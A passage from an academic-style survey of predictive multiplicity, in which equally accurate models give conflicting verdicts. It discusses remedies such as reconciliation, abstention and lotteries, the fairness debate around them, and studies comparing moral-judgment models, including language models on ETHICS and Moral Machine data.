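The condition fails for the four linear classifiers. If their classifications are treated as predictions of 0 or 1, each has an MSE of 0.25. The average of models A and B has an MSE of 0.125, because it predicts 0.5 on the 50 cases where they conflict and is right on the rest. A larger model could therefore do much better, so this much disagreement between A and B is consistent with the theorem.

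Even a small bound on $D$ allows large disagreements about individuals. Suppose doubling a network's size would lower its MSE from 0.200 to 0.199, and both trained networks are within 0.001 of the best for their size. Then $D$ is at most 0.008, but up to 20% of people could receive estimates that differ by 20 percentage points or more. The theorem also covers only two models at a time, so a different pair could disagree about different people, and ambiguity could be much higher.

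It is also hard to know in advance how large a model has to be. If the error lies between 0 and 1, doubling the size can lower it by 0.01 no more than 100 times, so the improvement must eventually fall below 0.01. In the worst case, reaching that point might take a network with about $2^{100}$ units, which nobody could build. Eaton and colleagues expect error to level off much sooner in practice, and they recommend training models of increasing size to check. They suggest their result may help explain why large language models agree with one another more than they would if their errors were random.

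### Unpredictable outcomes and undecided models

When models disagree on a case, the outcome may be partly random (aleatoric uncertainty), or the data may not determine which model is right (epistemic uncertainty). The spread of the models' scores helps distinguish the two.

Suppose all the good models give defendant A a risk of about 50%, while half of them give defendant B a risk of 10% and the other half 90%. With a cut-off of 50%, the models may split evenly on both defendants, and both have an average score of about 50%. A standard method distinguishes the two cases using entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a probability and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. The entropy of the average score is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the models' individual scores leaves the part due to disagreement between the models.

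| Defendant | Models' scores | Total uncertainty | Average within each model | From conflict between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all about 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | about 0 |
| B | half 10%, half 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

For defendant A, according to all the models, the recorded features don't predict the outcome. Choosing a different model or collecting more records of the same kind won't help, although a new feature might. For defendant B, each model makes a fairly confident prediction, and at least half of them are badly wrong about the risk. More data on similar people could show which ones, if such data exist and the model class can fit them.

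The eleventh kidney pair, on which the age rule and the drinking rule conflict, resembles defendant B. More decisions by the panel on similar pairs could show which rule better predicts its choices, unless the panel's members are evenly divided on them.

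## What can be done when good models conflict?

The hospital can't wait for more of the panel's decisions before it gives the kidney to one of the two patients. A developer in this position can try to make the models agree, or accept the conflict and decide how to treat the people it affects.

### Reporting the conflict

Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the error rate, so that the people affected can have a say in which model an agency uses, or whether it uses one at all. They don't recommend a general method for resolving conflicts. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that standard machine-learning software could automatically check for conflicts and warn the developer.

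Reporting how often models conflict doesn't change any decisions. An applicant who learns that 20% of a bank's decisions depend on the choice of model still doesn't know whether hers is one of them. She would need a figure for her own case, which Frohnapfel and colleagues propose under the AI Act. The overall figure can also be far too low if the developer searches only briefly for competing models and misses most of the conflict.

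### Choosing by a second criterion

If many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them for some other quality, which Black and colleagues see as an opportunity. A bank could pick the model whose approval rates differ least between racial groups. It could also pick one that relies on things applicants can change, so that rejected applicants have a realistic way to qualify later. The near-optimal set may contain models that have such qualities without being less accurate, although developers often assume there is a trade-off.

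The law can require companies to choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. In 2022, Black and colleagues pointed to the official commentary on the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibited lending practices that had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet. An equally accurate model with smaller disparities would be such a means. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for these models and use them.

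But a second criterion often leaves many models tied. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues took the linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best and looked for those with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups. They found 102 competing models that were also within 1% of the best on this criterion. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites evidence that adding more criteria does not resolve the problem in deep learning, and a proof that some multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

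Marx and colleagues support this approach only when the second criterion is a genuine goal, not just a way to choose between the models. A bank has good reason to prefer a model with smaller racial disparities, but that doesn't explain why a particular applicant should be the one who loses out.

The freedom to choose among good models can also be abused. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (Cavus, 2026) studied calibration, which adjusts a model's scores so that, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% default. On nine credit datasets, adjusting badly calibrated models reduced the conflict between them. Adjusting models that were already well calibrated could increase both the conflict and the calibration error, probably because flexible methods fitted noise in the limited adjustment data. Cavus warns that someone could choose a calibration method to change one applicant's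 verdict while the model still passed the usual checks on overall performance.

### Abstaining

A system can withhold its prediction when good models conflict. How often it does so depends on what counts as a conflict. On the COMPAS data, a court would get no prediction in 44% of cases if the system withheld one whenever a single linear classifier disagreed, but in only about a quarter of cases if random forests had to split almost evenly. The strictest rule accepts a prediction only when all the models agree, and a developer could apply the same rule to surrogate models.

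When a model abstains, someone still has to decide the case. Meyer and colleagues observe that papers on abstention rarely explain how, and that doing nothing often has the same effect as an unfavorable decision. For example, a bank that abstains on a loan application has effectively refused the loan.

The bank can instead refer cases where the models conflict to a human expert, but this takes time and money, and if there are many such cases, the bank saves little by using a model at all. Meyer and colleagues suggest using an ensemble to reduce the conflict and sending only the remaining cases to a person. They suggest that the bank consider a published set of simple guidelines instead of machine learning if too many cases remain.

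The expert may predict no better than the models. A loan officer is also predicting whether the applicant will repay, and another officer might disagree. The kidney panel is different because the rules were built to predict its choices. Whatever the panel chooses for the eleventh pair is therefore the correct label, although the choice could still be morally wrong.

### Averaging and voting

An ensemble combines several models, usually by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. If random starting weights push one model's score too high, the others may balance it out, so two large ensembles built in the same way usually conflict less than two single models. Training a single, more flexible model instead may increase conflict. Black and colleagues explain that such models can be more accurate and still conflict more, because their predictions depend more on random choices during training.

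An ensemble produces a single decision even when its models split 51 to 50. Meyer and colleagues point out that this hides the disagreement and makes the decision harder to challenge. The decision can also depend on how the developer combines the models. Suppose three models estimate an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 90%, 45% and 45%, and the cut-off is 50%. Averaging the estimates gives 60%, so she is accepted, but a majority vote rejects her by two to one.

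### Reconciling two models

Averaging gives conflicting models equal weight even when the data could show that one of them is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the conflict to find which model to correct. Nobody can check whether one borrower's risk of default is 30% or 70%, because she will either default or not. But if two models' average risks for a large group of borrowers are very different, the share that defaults can't match both.

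Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers that it didn't use to train either model. Models P and Q give the same scores to 800 of them. The other 200 fall into two groups:

| Group | Borrowers | Risk from model P | Risk from model Q | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 100 | 30% | 70% | 40% |

The models are equally accurate overall. The bank decides to count a gap of more than 20 percentage points between their predictions for a borrower as a disagreement, and to stop once the models disagree on fewer than 5% of borrowers. At the start, they disagree on 20%.

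Each round begins by splitting the borrowers into those who score higher under P and those who score higher under Q. For each model in each group, the bank squares the average error and multiplies it by the group's share of all borrowers, then looks for the largest result. In group 1, P's scores are 30 points too high on average, which gives 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009, and Q's are 10 points too low, which gives 0.001. Group 2 is the mirror image, so the two groups tie and the bank may start with either.

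Suppose it starts with P in group 1. It subtracts 30 points from P's score for all 100 borrowers, so their scores drop from 70% to 40%. The reduction in P's mean squared error is exactly the quantity the bank has just calculated:

$$\mu(g)\,\Delta^2 = 0.1 \times 0.3^2 = 0.009$$

Here $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all borrowers and $\Delta$ is the size of the correction. The models now differ by only 10 points in group 1. The next round corrects Q in group 2 in the same way, and after that the bank can stop. With a cut-off of 50%, the models originally disagreed on 200 borrowers, and now they agree on all of them.

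The procedure always ends. If the models' averages for a group are at least $d$ apart, one of them must be at least $d/2$ away from the true rate, so there is always a worthwhile correction to make. Each correction lowers one model's squared error by a minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the initial squared errors and the bank stops when the models disagree on less than a share $s$ of borrowers, the number of rounds is at most

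$$(B_1 + B_2)\,\frac{16}{s\,d^2}$$

With the bank's limits and squared errors of 0.2, the maximum is 3,200 rounds, although this example takes two. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complex the models are, but it grows roughly in proportion to $1/(s^3d^2)$, so halving the share of people on whom the models may disagree takes about eight times as much data.

### What reconciliation leaves unresolved

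Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models can't disagree substantially unless at least one of them can be improved. This is consistent with the many findings of conflict among the best models in a class, because a corrected model may no longer belong to the class. For example, a linear classifier with a special correction for one group is no longer linear. After many such corrections, a simple scoring rule could become too complicated for a court or a borrower to follow.

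Agreement also doesn't make the models right. In the earlier example with 100 cases, reconciling linear models A and B would make both assign a score of 50% to every case where they conflict, even though a small decision tree can label all of those cases correctly. Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth.

Reconciled scores can also fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. After reconciliation, the two models give the borrowers in group 1 risks of 40% and 30%, so a bank that rejects anyone above 35% would still reject them under one model and accept them under the other.

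Models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, one of the last 1% of people on whom two models still disagree. They can't tell him which model is right. But they argue that because few people are in his position, the decision-maker can refer him to a panel of experts or give him the benefit of the doubt.

### Reconciling 25 models

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, published in January 2026, tested three kinds of correction on pools of 25 good models:

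- Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most. It moves the less accurate one partly toward the true labels and partly toward the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if it reduces error on held-out cases.
- Local patching corrects a model's score for a person if the model was consistently too high or too low for similar people.
- Outlier correction changes the labels of cases that contradict a confident average prediction.

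The main measure of conflict was the share of cases on which two models' scores differed by more than 5 percentage points, averaged over all pairs of models. Pairwise reconciliation alone cut that share by 91% to more than 99%, depending on the dataset. The table compares each method's accuracy with that of averaging the uncorrected models.

| Method | Income | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Moving home | Travel time |
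|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reconciliation | +0.28% | −0.73% | +0.99% | +2.58% |
| Reconciliation and local patching | −0.35% | −2.27% | −0.08% | −2.34% |
| All three corrections | +0.25% | −0.74% | +0.91% | +2.42% |
| Best single model | +0.37% | +0.43% | −0.06% | +2.61% |
| Majority vote | +0.07% | +0.12% | −0.76% | −0.54% |
| Random model for each case | −0.95% | −3.29% | −1.17% | −4.16% |

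These are relative changes, so if averaging is 68% accurate, a loss of 0.73% is half a percentage point. Pairwise reconciliation therefore removed nearly all the measured conflict with little or no loss of accuracy. It lost accuracy only on COMPAS, which fits the warning in *Ethical and Fairness Implications of Model Multiplicity* (Sokol, 2022) that technical remedies can worsen some measures of performance. Using the best single model was more accurate than reconciliation on three of the four datasets, so the main benefit of reconciliation is agreement between models.

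That agreement is only among the 25 corrected models. Because the method pulls them toward their own average, a different 25 might produce different scores, and the measures of conflict don't test for this. Outlier correction may also change labels that are correct. If a man with a low predicted risk reoffends, changing his label removes evidence that people like him sometimes reoffend.

### Drawing lots

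A developer can also keep several good models and pick one at random for each decision. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, recommend this for hiring and lending. They imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model finds all the qualified applicants except Juan, and an equally accurate one finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the same model, either Juan or Alice never gets an interview. If each employer draws a model at random, both have a chance, and every interview is still based on an accurate model's prediction.

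Having each employer choose a good model at random can greatly raise an applicant's chance of being accepted somewhere. Suppose 40% of the good models would accept an applicant, and she applies to ten employers. If they all use the same model and it rejects her, all ten employers reject her. If each draws a model independently, she has a 99.4% chance of at least one acceptance. But random choice doesn't help someone whom all the good models wrongly reject, and models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

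Drawing a model at random for each case (bottom row of the table) was 1% to 4% less accurate than averaging, because averaging cancels out some of the individual models' errors. Random drawing was also less accurate than the best single model on every dataset.

Choosing a model at random is also different from choosing people at random. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 equally qualified applicants, but a lottery among models can produce only the few lists that those models recommend. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues examine possible allocations in this way and question whether sets of good models provide the fairness that others have promised.

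### Giving the favorable verdict

When good models conflict, the decision-maker can use the prediction most favorable to the person, as Singh and Castillo's lowest-score rule would do for Catalan prisoners. The person then has no complaint about the choice of model, but others may be harmed. If the bank had lent to all 200 borrowers on whom P and Q first conflicted, 80 would have defaulted. The rule is therefore easiest to defend when few people are affected or when a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval.

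The rule can't work when the supply is fixed. Meyer and colleagues give the example of airline upgrades, where there may not be enough seats for every passenger whom at least one model selects. The kidney is an extreme case, because a verdict that favors one patient denies the kidney to the other.

### Does the conflict wrong anyone?

Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity creates a "crisis in justifiability". A bank usually defends a rejection by saying its model is the most accurate available. If an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the bank can no longer use accuracy to justify rejecting this applicant. Black and colleagues also distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody thought about, from a random one, which someone deliberately left to chance. On this view, a bank that never looked for other models is less able to justify its decision than one that considered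 them and chose among them at random.

Creel and Hellman think that an arbitrary decision by a single company doesn't usually wrong anyone. A model follows rules, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained. The most plausible complaint is that the model serves the company's aims badly, for example by rejecting borrowers who would have repaid. But a borrower has no right to have a lender pursue its profits efficiently. A lender does wrong someone if it discriminates by race, and may do so if it abandons criteria it has announced, but arbitrariness isn't what makes the decision wrong in either case.

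Creel and Hellman's view changes when many companies use the same model, or different models trained on the same data. If one lender wrongly rejects a person, all the others may then reject her too. Being shut out of credit or employment altogether is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary model can't justify it. Even a model that serves the lenders' interests may not justify so much harm. Creel and Hellman therefore favor drawing lots to break up the pattern of repeated rejection.

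US credit law seems to support Black and colleagues, since it requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Creel and Hellman instead explain such rules as ways to help expose racial discrimination, show people what to improve, and let them correct errors, such as a record of a bankruptcy that never happened. None of these purposes depends on a general right to non-arbitrary decisions.

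The dispute is about whether a decision-maker owes each person a reason for the decision. That duty is hard to establish for a private lender with many competitors, and easier to establish for a court. Creel and Hellman concentrate on lenders and employers, though they believe their argument applies more widely. Even by their standard, a defendant has a strong complaint, because he can't take his case to a second court that uses a different model. A single risk tool can exclude him as completely as a model shared by every bank excludes a borrower.

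The two positions also imply different remedies. A bank that reconciles its models can defend its decisions better. But if all banks reconciled their models with one another, an applicant rejected by one would have little chance of approval elsewhere. Black and colleagues themselves consider the differences between companies' models a protection against this.

### What lay people prefer

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 American adults about eight uses of AI, including tumor detection, tax audits and airline upgrades. Participants rated the fairness of a system, learned that an equally good model often disagreed with it, and rated it again. Overall ratings didn't change significantly. Participants became slightly less confident that the outcomes would be good or fair, but slightly more willing to say that using the system was appropriate.

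Participants had much stronger views about remedies. When choosing between pairs of them, they picked a human expert 79.5% of the time it was offered and a random outcome only 27.9% of the time. They also disliked keeping the original model's verdict, while training a more complex model was fairly popular. The preference for a human was stronger when the stakes were high. Participants liked giving people the favorable verdict more for rewards than for punishments, although Singh and Castillo defend it only for punishments.

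These answers are evidence against ignoring the conflict, but they don't show that drawing lots is unfair. Participants considered hypothetical cases, and the extra costs they saw were small, such as $5 on an airline ticket. Nobody told them that their own verdict depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may expect to appeal to a human for the right answer. That expectation is reasonable when an expert can notice something the models missed, such as a tumor on a scan. It is less reasonable when informed experts would disagree, because the verdict would then depend on which expert took the case.

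## Do models of moral judgment conflict on hard cases?

Models trained on people's moral judgments may conflict on questions that people disagree about. No published study appears to have measured ambiguity for a moral classifier, meaning how many of its verdicts depend on the choice of model. The best available evidence comes from studies that compared several moral models for other reasons.

### Two models of the Moral Machine data

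The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which participants choose whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used about 15 million of these decisions, all involving an empty car that must either stay in its lane and hit one group or swerve and hit another.

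They first fitted a readable choice model. It gives a value to each of 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and adds up the values in each group. It subtracts a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve, and another if the group is crossing illegally. If the two groups end up with values $v_A$ and $v_B$, the predicted probability that a participant saves group A is

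$$P(\text{save A}) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A} + e^{v_B}}$$

This model has 22 adjustable numbers. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network with more than 3,000, using the same information about each dilemma. On dilemmas held back from training, the choice model predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly and the network 76.8%. Both models learned from people's decisions, so the choice model is an alternative to the network rather than a surrogate for it.

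The two models' predictions differed most when the car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. In one such dilemma, the choice model predicted a probability of 0.699 that a participant would choose to kill the human, and the network predicted 0.272. Of the 2,541 people who faced the dilemma, 30.1% chose to kill the human. The models also predicted opposite majority choices in the next four dilemmas on the list, and the network matched the majority of participants in all four.

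The choice model was wrong because both penalties applied to the human, who was crossing illegally and could be saved only by swerving. Together, the penalties outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal.

The models' overall accuracies differed by only 1.2 percentage points, which gave little indication of this disagreement. On the dilemma with 2,541 participants, the network predicted 69.9% of decisions correctly and the choice model 30.1%, a gap of about 40 points. If the network had the same advantage wherever the two models conflicted, conflicts on just 3% of decisions would explain the whole difference in overall accuracy. That difference is slightly too large for a tolerance of one point, so the original pair is an example of predictive multiplicity only under a looser tolerance.

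### How the data settled the conflict

Agrawal and colleagues repaired the choice model by adding principles, including one that favors humans over animals regardless of who is crossing legally or whether the car has to swerve. In the dilemma above, raising the human's value by about 1.7 would reduce the predicted probability of killing the human from 0.699 to 0.301, matching participants' actual choices.

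The first round of repairs added six comparisons, including humans against animals and young against old, and raised accuracy to 76.0%. Finer comparisons, such as pregnant women against other people, raised it to 76.4%. Combinations of principles, such as a rule for humans crossing illegally in the car's path, eventually raised it to 76.8%, the same as the network's accuracy.

Equally accurate models can still give different verdicts, though. The network was still very slightly better at ranking decisions by probability, so the models' predictions were not identical. The repairs could also cause new errors. Once the choice model favored humans over animals, it began to make mistakes about criminals, whom participants were less willing to save. Agrawal and colleagues added a separate rule for criminals and tested it on new participants, who chose between saving a person and saving a dog. These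 participants saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than they saved other people.

Data could settle the original conflict because thousands of people had answered the same question and most of them agreed. The choice model lacked a principle that many of them seemed to follow. But a large number of answers to one dilemma can mislead. In another dilemma, 99.4% of 649 recorded decisions were to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% of decisions were to kill the humans, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the odd result as noise and trusted the models instead.

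These comparisons show which model predicts participants better. They can't show whether a criminal's life ought to count for less.

### A small transformer trained on the same source

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on Moral Machine data. The model has only about 104,000 adjustable weights and was 77.1% accurate on held-out scenarios. Agrawal and colleagues used a different selection of the data, so the two teams' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

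Goel and colleagues tried four sizes of network, with accuracies from 76.5% to 77.5%. They chose one of the smaller networks because it was easier to study, and they don't report how often the four gave different verdicts. Based on accuracy alone, two networks that err on 22.5% and 23.5% of scenarios could conflict on anywhere from 1% to 46% of them.

They did compare the chosen network with a much simpler rule. They used the network's choices to estimate a weight for each type of character, then added up the weights on each side. The network agreed with this rule on 92.1% of 350,000 test scenarios. Always picking the more common answer would have matched the rule on 77.7%. The rule therefore gave a different verdict from the network on about one scenario in 13, even though its weights came from the network's choices.

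### Models of individual people's kidney decisions

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for each of 55 people from two earlier studies, because people use different rules for allocating kidneys. They trained each model on 70% of a person's choices between pairs of patients and tested it on the rest.

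Several types of model averaged 88% to 90% accuracy in both studies. They included logistic regression and the team's own two-stage model, which transforms each feature before adding up the results. The two-stage model can learn, for example, that a person cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many.

The models could describe the same person's reasoning differently. For one participant, both models treated dependents and drinking as the most important features and past crimes as mostly irrelevant. But in the two-stage model, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression showed neither pattern. The two-stage model was 78% accurate for this participant and logistic regression was 76% accurate. Accuracy varied by 4 or 5 points between repeated tests, so a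 2-point difference is weak evidence for either description.

Rules this different can easily lead to different choices. Suppose one patient has three dependents and another has one, but the first drinks somewhat more. The two-stage model treats three dependents as nearly the same as one, so it would probably pick the lighter drinker. Logistic regression gives each extra dependent full weight and might pick the patient with three dependents. The main text of the paper doesn't report how often the models disagree.

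Cousins and colleagues also simulated decision-makers whose rules they knew. One gave a patient a point for gaining more years of life, a point for having any dependents, and a point for waiting more than six years, then added random noise to the difference in points. The two-stage model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time, which logistic regression and a decision tree did not clearly show. Yet its accuracy was 76%, compared with 74% for logistic regression. When choices are noisy, a model can miss important parts of someone's rule and still predict nearly as well as a model that captures them.

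### Three language models with nearly equal scores

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring conflict between equally accurate moral models. They selected 500 questions from ETHICS, a collection of short moral problems, such as whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. Three people answered each question, and the majority's answer became the label.

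Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the label on 88.9% of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. Pairs of these models agreed on 91.2% of questions on average, so they disagreed on about 8.8%. Each question had two possible answers, so any disagreement among the three models was a two-to-one split, which put two of the three pairs in conflict. The models must therefore have split on about 13% of the questions, even though their accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of one another.

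The 13% comes from models that three companies built separately and that nobody trained specifically to predict these labels, so it doesn't estimate ambiguity for a whole near-optimal set. Adding more models with similar accuracy could increase the number of questions with conflicting verdicts but not reduce it. The published averages also don't show whether the models split on the same questions as the people did.

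The models shared most of their errors. Each model differed from the human label on about 11% of questions, and a typical pair made the same error on about 7%. In one case, a person claimed to deserve good publicity from a customer after selling him a nice truck. All the human annotators who labeled the case considered this reasonable, but none of the three models did.

The models and annotators could also give different reasons for the same verdict. In one question, a driver claimed he didn't owe a toll because he had stolen the car. All the models and annotators rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while the models marked it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and that the majority label isn't moral truth.

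### Five language models on 100 scenarios

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) asked five language models for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model answered every scenario three times, and its most common answer for that scenario became its verdict.

Madur measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected if verdicts were assigned to scenarios at random:

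$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Over all 100 scenarios, alpha was 0.78. Two randomly chosen models disagreed on roughly 10% of the scenarios, compared with roughly 44% expected by chance.

All five models agreed on 79 scenarios, including the classic case of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. On the other 21, alpha was only 0.08. That low figure doesn't by itself show that agreement collapses on hard cases, because Madur selected the 21 scenarios for the models' disagreement about them. If even one of five models dissents, at least four of the ten pairs conflict. About half of all pairs would conflict by chance, so alpha could hardly have exceeded 0.2 on any set chosen this way. Madur acknowledges that the contrast between the two sets is partly a result of the selection.

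On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed about a disputed scenario. A four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement and a three-to-two split leaves four, so about 15 of the disputed scenarios had one dissenting model and about six had two.

The disputed scenarios include pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, breaking taboos without harming anyone, and editing the genes of embryos. Philosophers have long argued about several of these. But Madur didn't collect human verdicts, so the study can't show that the models disagree on the same cases as informed people do.

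Turning on the models' "thinking" mode, in which they reason before answering, raised the average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7. Some increase was likely anyway, because scenarios chosen for high disagreement tend to show less of it in a second test. In four scenarios where the models had all agreed, thinking led one model to disagree with the rest.

These results are only analogous to predictive multiplicity, because the scenarios have no correct labels. Without them, the models have no measured accuracy, and nobody can say which models belong in a near-optimal set. Two banks whose credit models conflict can at least check whether the models predict defaults equally well. The conflict among these five models might come from differences in quality, differences in training, or questions that have no agreed answer.

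### What does "accurate" mean when people disagree?

Adding labels would solve only part of this problem, because a label can hide a divided vote. If a share $p$ of people give the majority's verdict on a case, a model that gives the same verdict matches $p$ of their answers. A model that gives the opposite verdict matches $1 - p$, so choosing the minority's side costs

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

Predicting the minority verdict instead of the majority one lowers accuracy by 90 percentage points on a case that splits people 95 to 5, but by only 10 points on one that splits them 55 to 45. On an evenly split case, both verdicts are equally accurate, however many people answer. Accuracy is therefore least useful for ruling out conflicting models when people are closely divided.

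Suppose that out of 100 moral cases, 80 are easy and split people 95 to 5, while 20 are hard and split them 55 to 45. One model always gives the majority's verdict. A second model does the same on the easy cases but gives the minority's verdict on every hard one.

| | Majority model | Minority on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers matched, easy cases | 95% | 95% |
| Individual answers matched, hard cases | 55% | 45% |
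| Individual answers matched, all cases | 87% | 85% |
| Majority labels matched, all cases | 100% | 80% |

The models conflict on all 20 hard cases, but whether this counts as predictive multiplicity depends on how accuracy is measured. Their accuracy differs by only 2 points when measured against individual answers, so they would count as equally good under a two-point tolerance, and their conflicts would be predictive multiplicity. The gap grows to 20 points when accuracy is measured against majority labels, which is too large for the conflicts to count.

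Majority labels make the difference between these models look more certain than it is, because a small panel's label on a hard case depends heavily on who is on the panel. If a developer asks only three people about a case that splits the population 55 to 45, there is about a 43% chance that at least two of them will take the minority's side. The developer would then count a model's answer as an error if it matched the wider majority's verdict.

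Human disagreement also limits how accurate any model can be if it gives one verdict per case. In the kidney survey by Dickerson and colleagues, the limit is about 83% of individual responses. For the Moral Machine data, Agrawal and colleagues estimated a limit of 80.4% by predicting the most common decision in every dilemma. They calculated this from the same decisions they were predicting, so the true limit may be lower. Their best models reached 76.8%, which is close to this limit.

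Collecting more answers would measure a split more precisely but might not remove it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. People changed their minds in interviews by Keswani and colleagues, which suggests that thinking longer may resolve some moral disagreement, though not necessarily all of it.

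The choice of labels can even change which model is best. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used about 35,000 tweets that 23 people had labeled with the moral values each tweet expressed, such as care or fairness. They measured how well models predicted individual people's labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses a category or applies it too often. A standard language model scored 62.6, and a version that also learned how each person tended to label tweets scored 72.8.

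The more personal model did substantially worse than the standard one when Ren and colleagues tested both against a single combined label for each tweet, partly because they averaged its predictions for all 23 people, including people who had never labeled similar tweets. Still, the example shows that there may be no single most accurate model for moral data. A developer must first decide whose judgments the model should predict, which affects which models belong in the near-optimal set.

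### Do models conflict where people do?

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with people who classify texts for research, and found that the models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided the people. The evidence does not show that equally accurate models always split on the cases that divide people. If they did, developers could use conflict between models to find hard moral cases.

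In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) examined the exceptions. They trained eight image models to recognize emotions in photographs of faces, each labeled by up to ten people. The table counts the test photographs by whether the people and the models were unanimous.

| | Models unanimous | Models divided |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 815 | 186 |
| People divided | 1,195 | 1,376 |

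The eight models split on 54% of the photographs that divided people and on 19% of those that didn't. Conflict between models was therefore a sign of human disagreement, but the models all agreed on nearly half of the photographs that divided people. Singh and Pakrashi counted people as divided even if only one person dissented, so many of these photographs may not have been very ambiguous.

The models' unanimity probably comes from training on the most common human label for each photograph, which doesn't record whether the vote was ten to none or six to four. Moral classifiers trained on majority verdicts lose the same information, so they could all learn the same answer to a question that divides the public.

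Language models also tend to understate moral disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum, along with the verdicts its members gave. The researchers asked language models about each dilemma many times and compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the forum's. The shares were close when forum members largely agreed. When members were almost evenly split, the shares differed by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models, which often kept giving the same verdict.

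This gap doesn't mean the models' verdicts were wrong. A model that always sided with the majority would differ from people by almost nothing on a unanimous case and by 50 percentage points on an evenly split one. Russo and colleagues came somewhat closer to the human shares by pooling answers from several models, as one would expect if different models sometimes give different verdicts on the same dilemma.

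Dickerson and colleagues found similarly fixed answers about who should receive a kidney, but some models disagreed with each other. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favored the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the patient with fewer. Someone who repeatedly asked only one of these models could easily take its consistency as a sign that the question was settled.

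The closest study that measures multiplicity itself is about toxic language. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained language models to detect toxic posts, using different random seeds. For about 30% of texts, the verdict could change with the seed. The models often conflicted even on texts that human annotators had labeled unanimously, so conflict between models doesn't prove that a case is hard. The 30% figure may not carry over to moral judgment, because judging whether a post is toxic is a narrower task than judging whether an action is wrong.

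The Moral Machine data would allow a similar test for moral verdicts, because thousands of people answered some of the same dilemmas. Researchers could train many networks of nearly equal accuracy and compare how often they conflict on dilemmas that split people 55 to 45 and on those that split them 95 to 5. They would need to measure accuracy against both individual decisions and majority verdicts, since networks that are nearly equal on one measure may not be on the other.

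## Does a faithful surrogate share the network's verdict?

A surrogate with 95% fidelity gives a different verdict from the network on one case in 20. Someone who reads the surrogate's rule to learn how the network decides hard moral cases needs to know whether those are the cases where the two differ, and whether another equally faithful surrogate would give the opposite verdict.

### The network's outputs as labels

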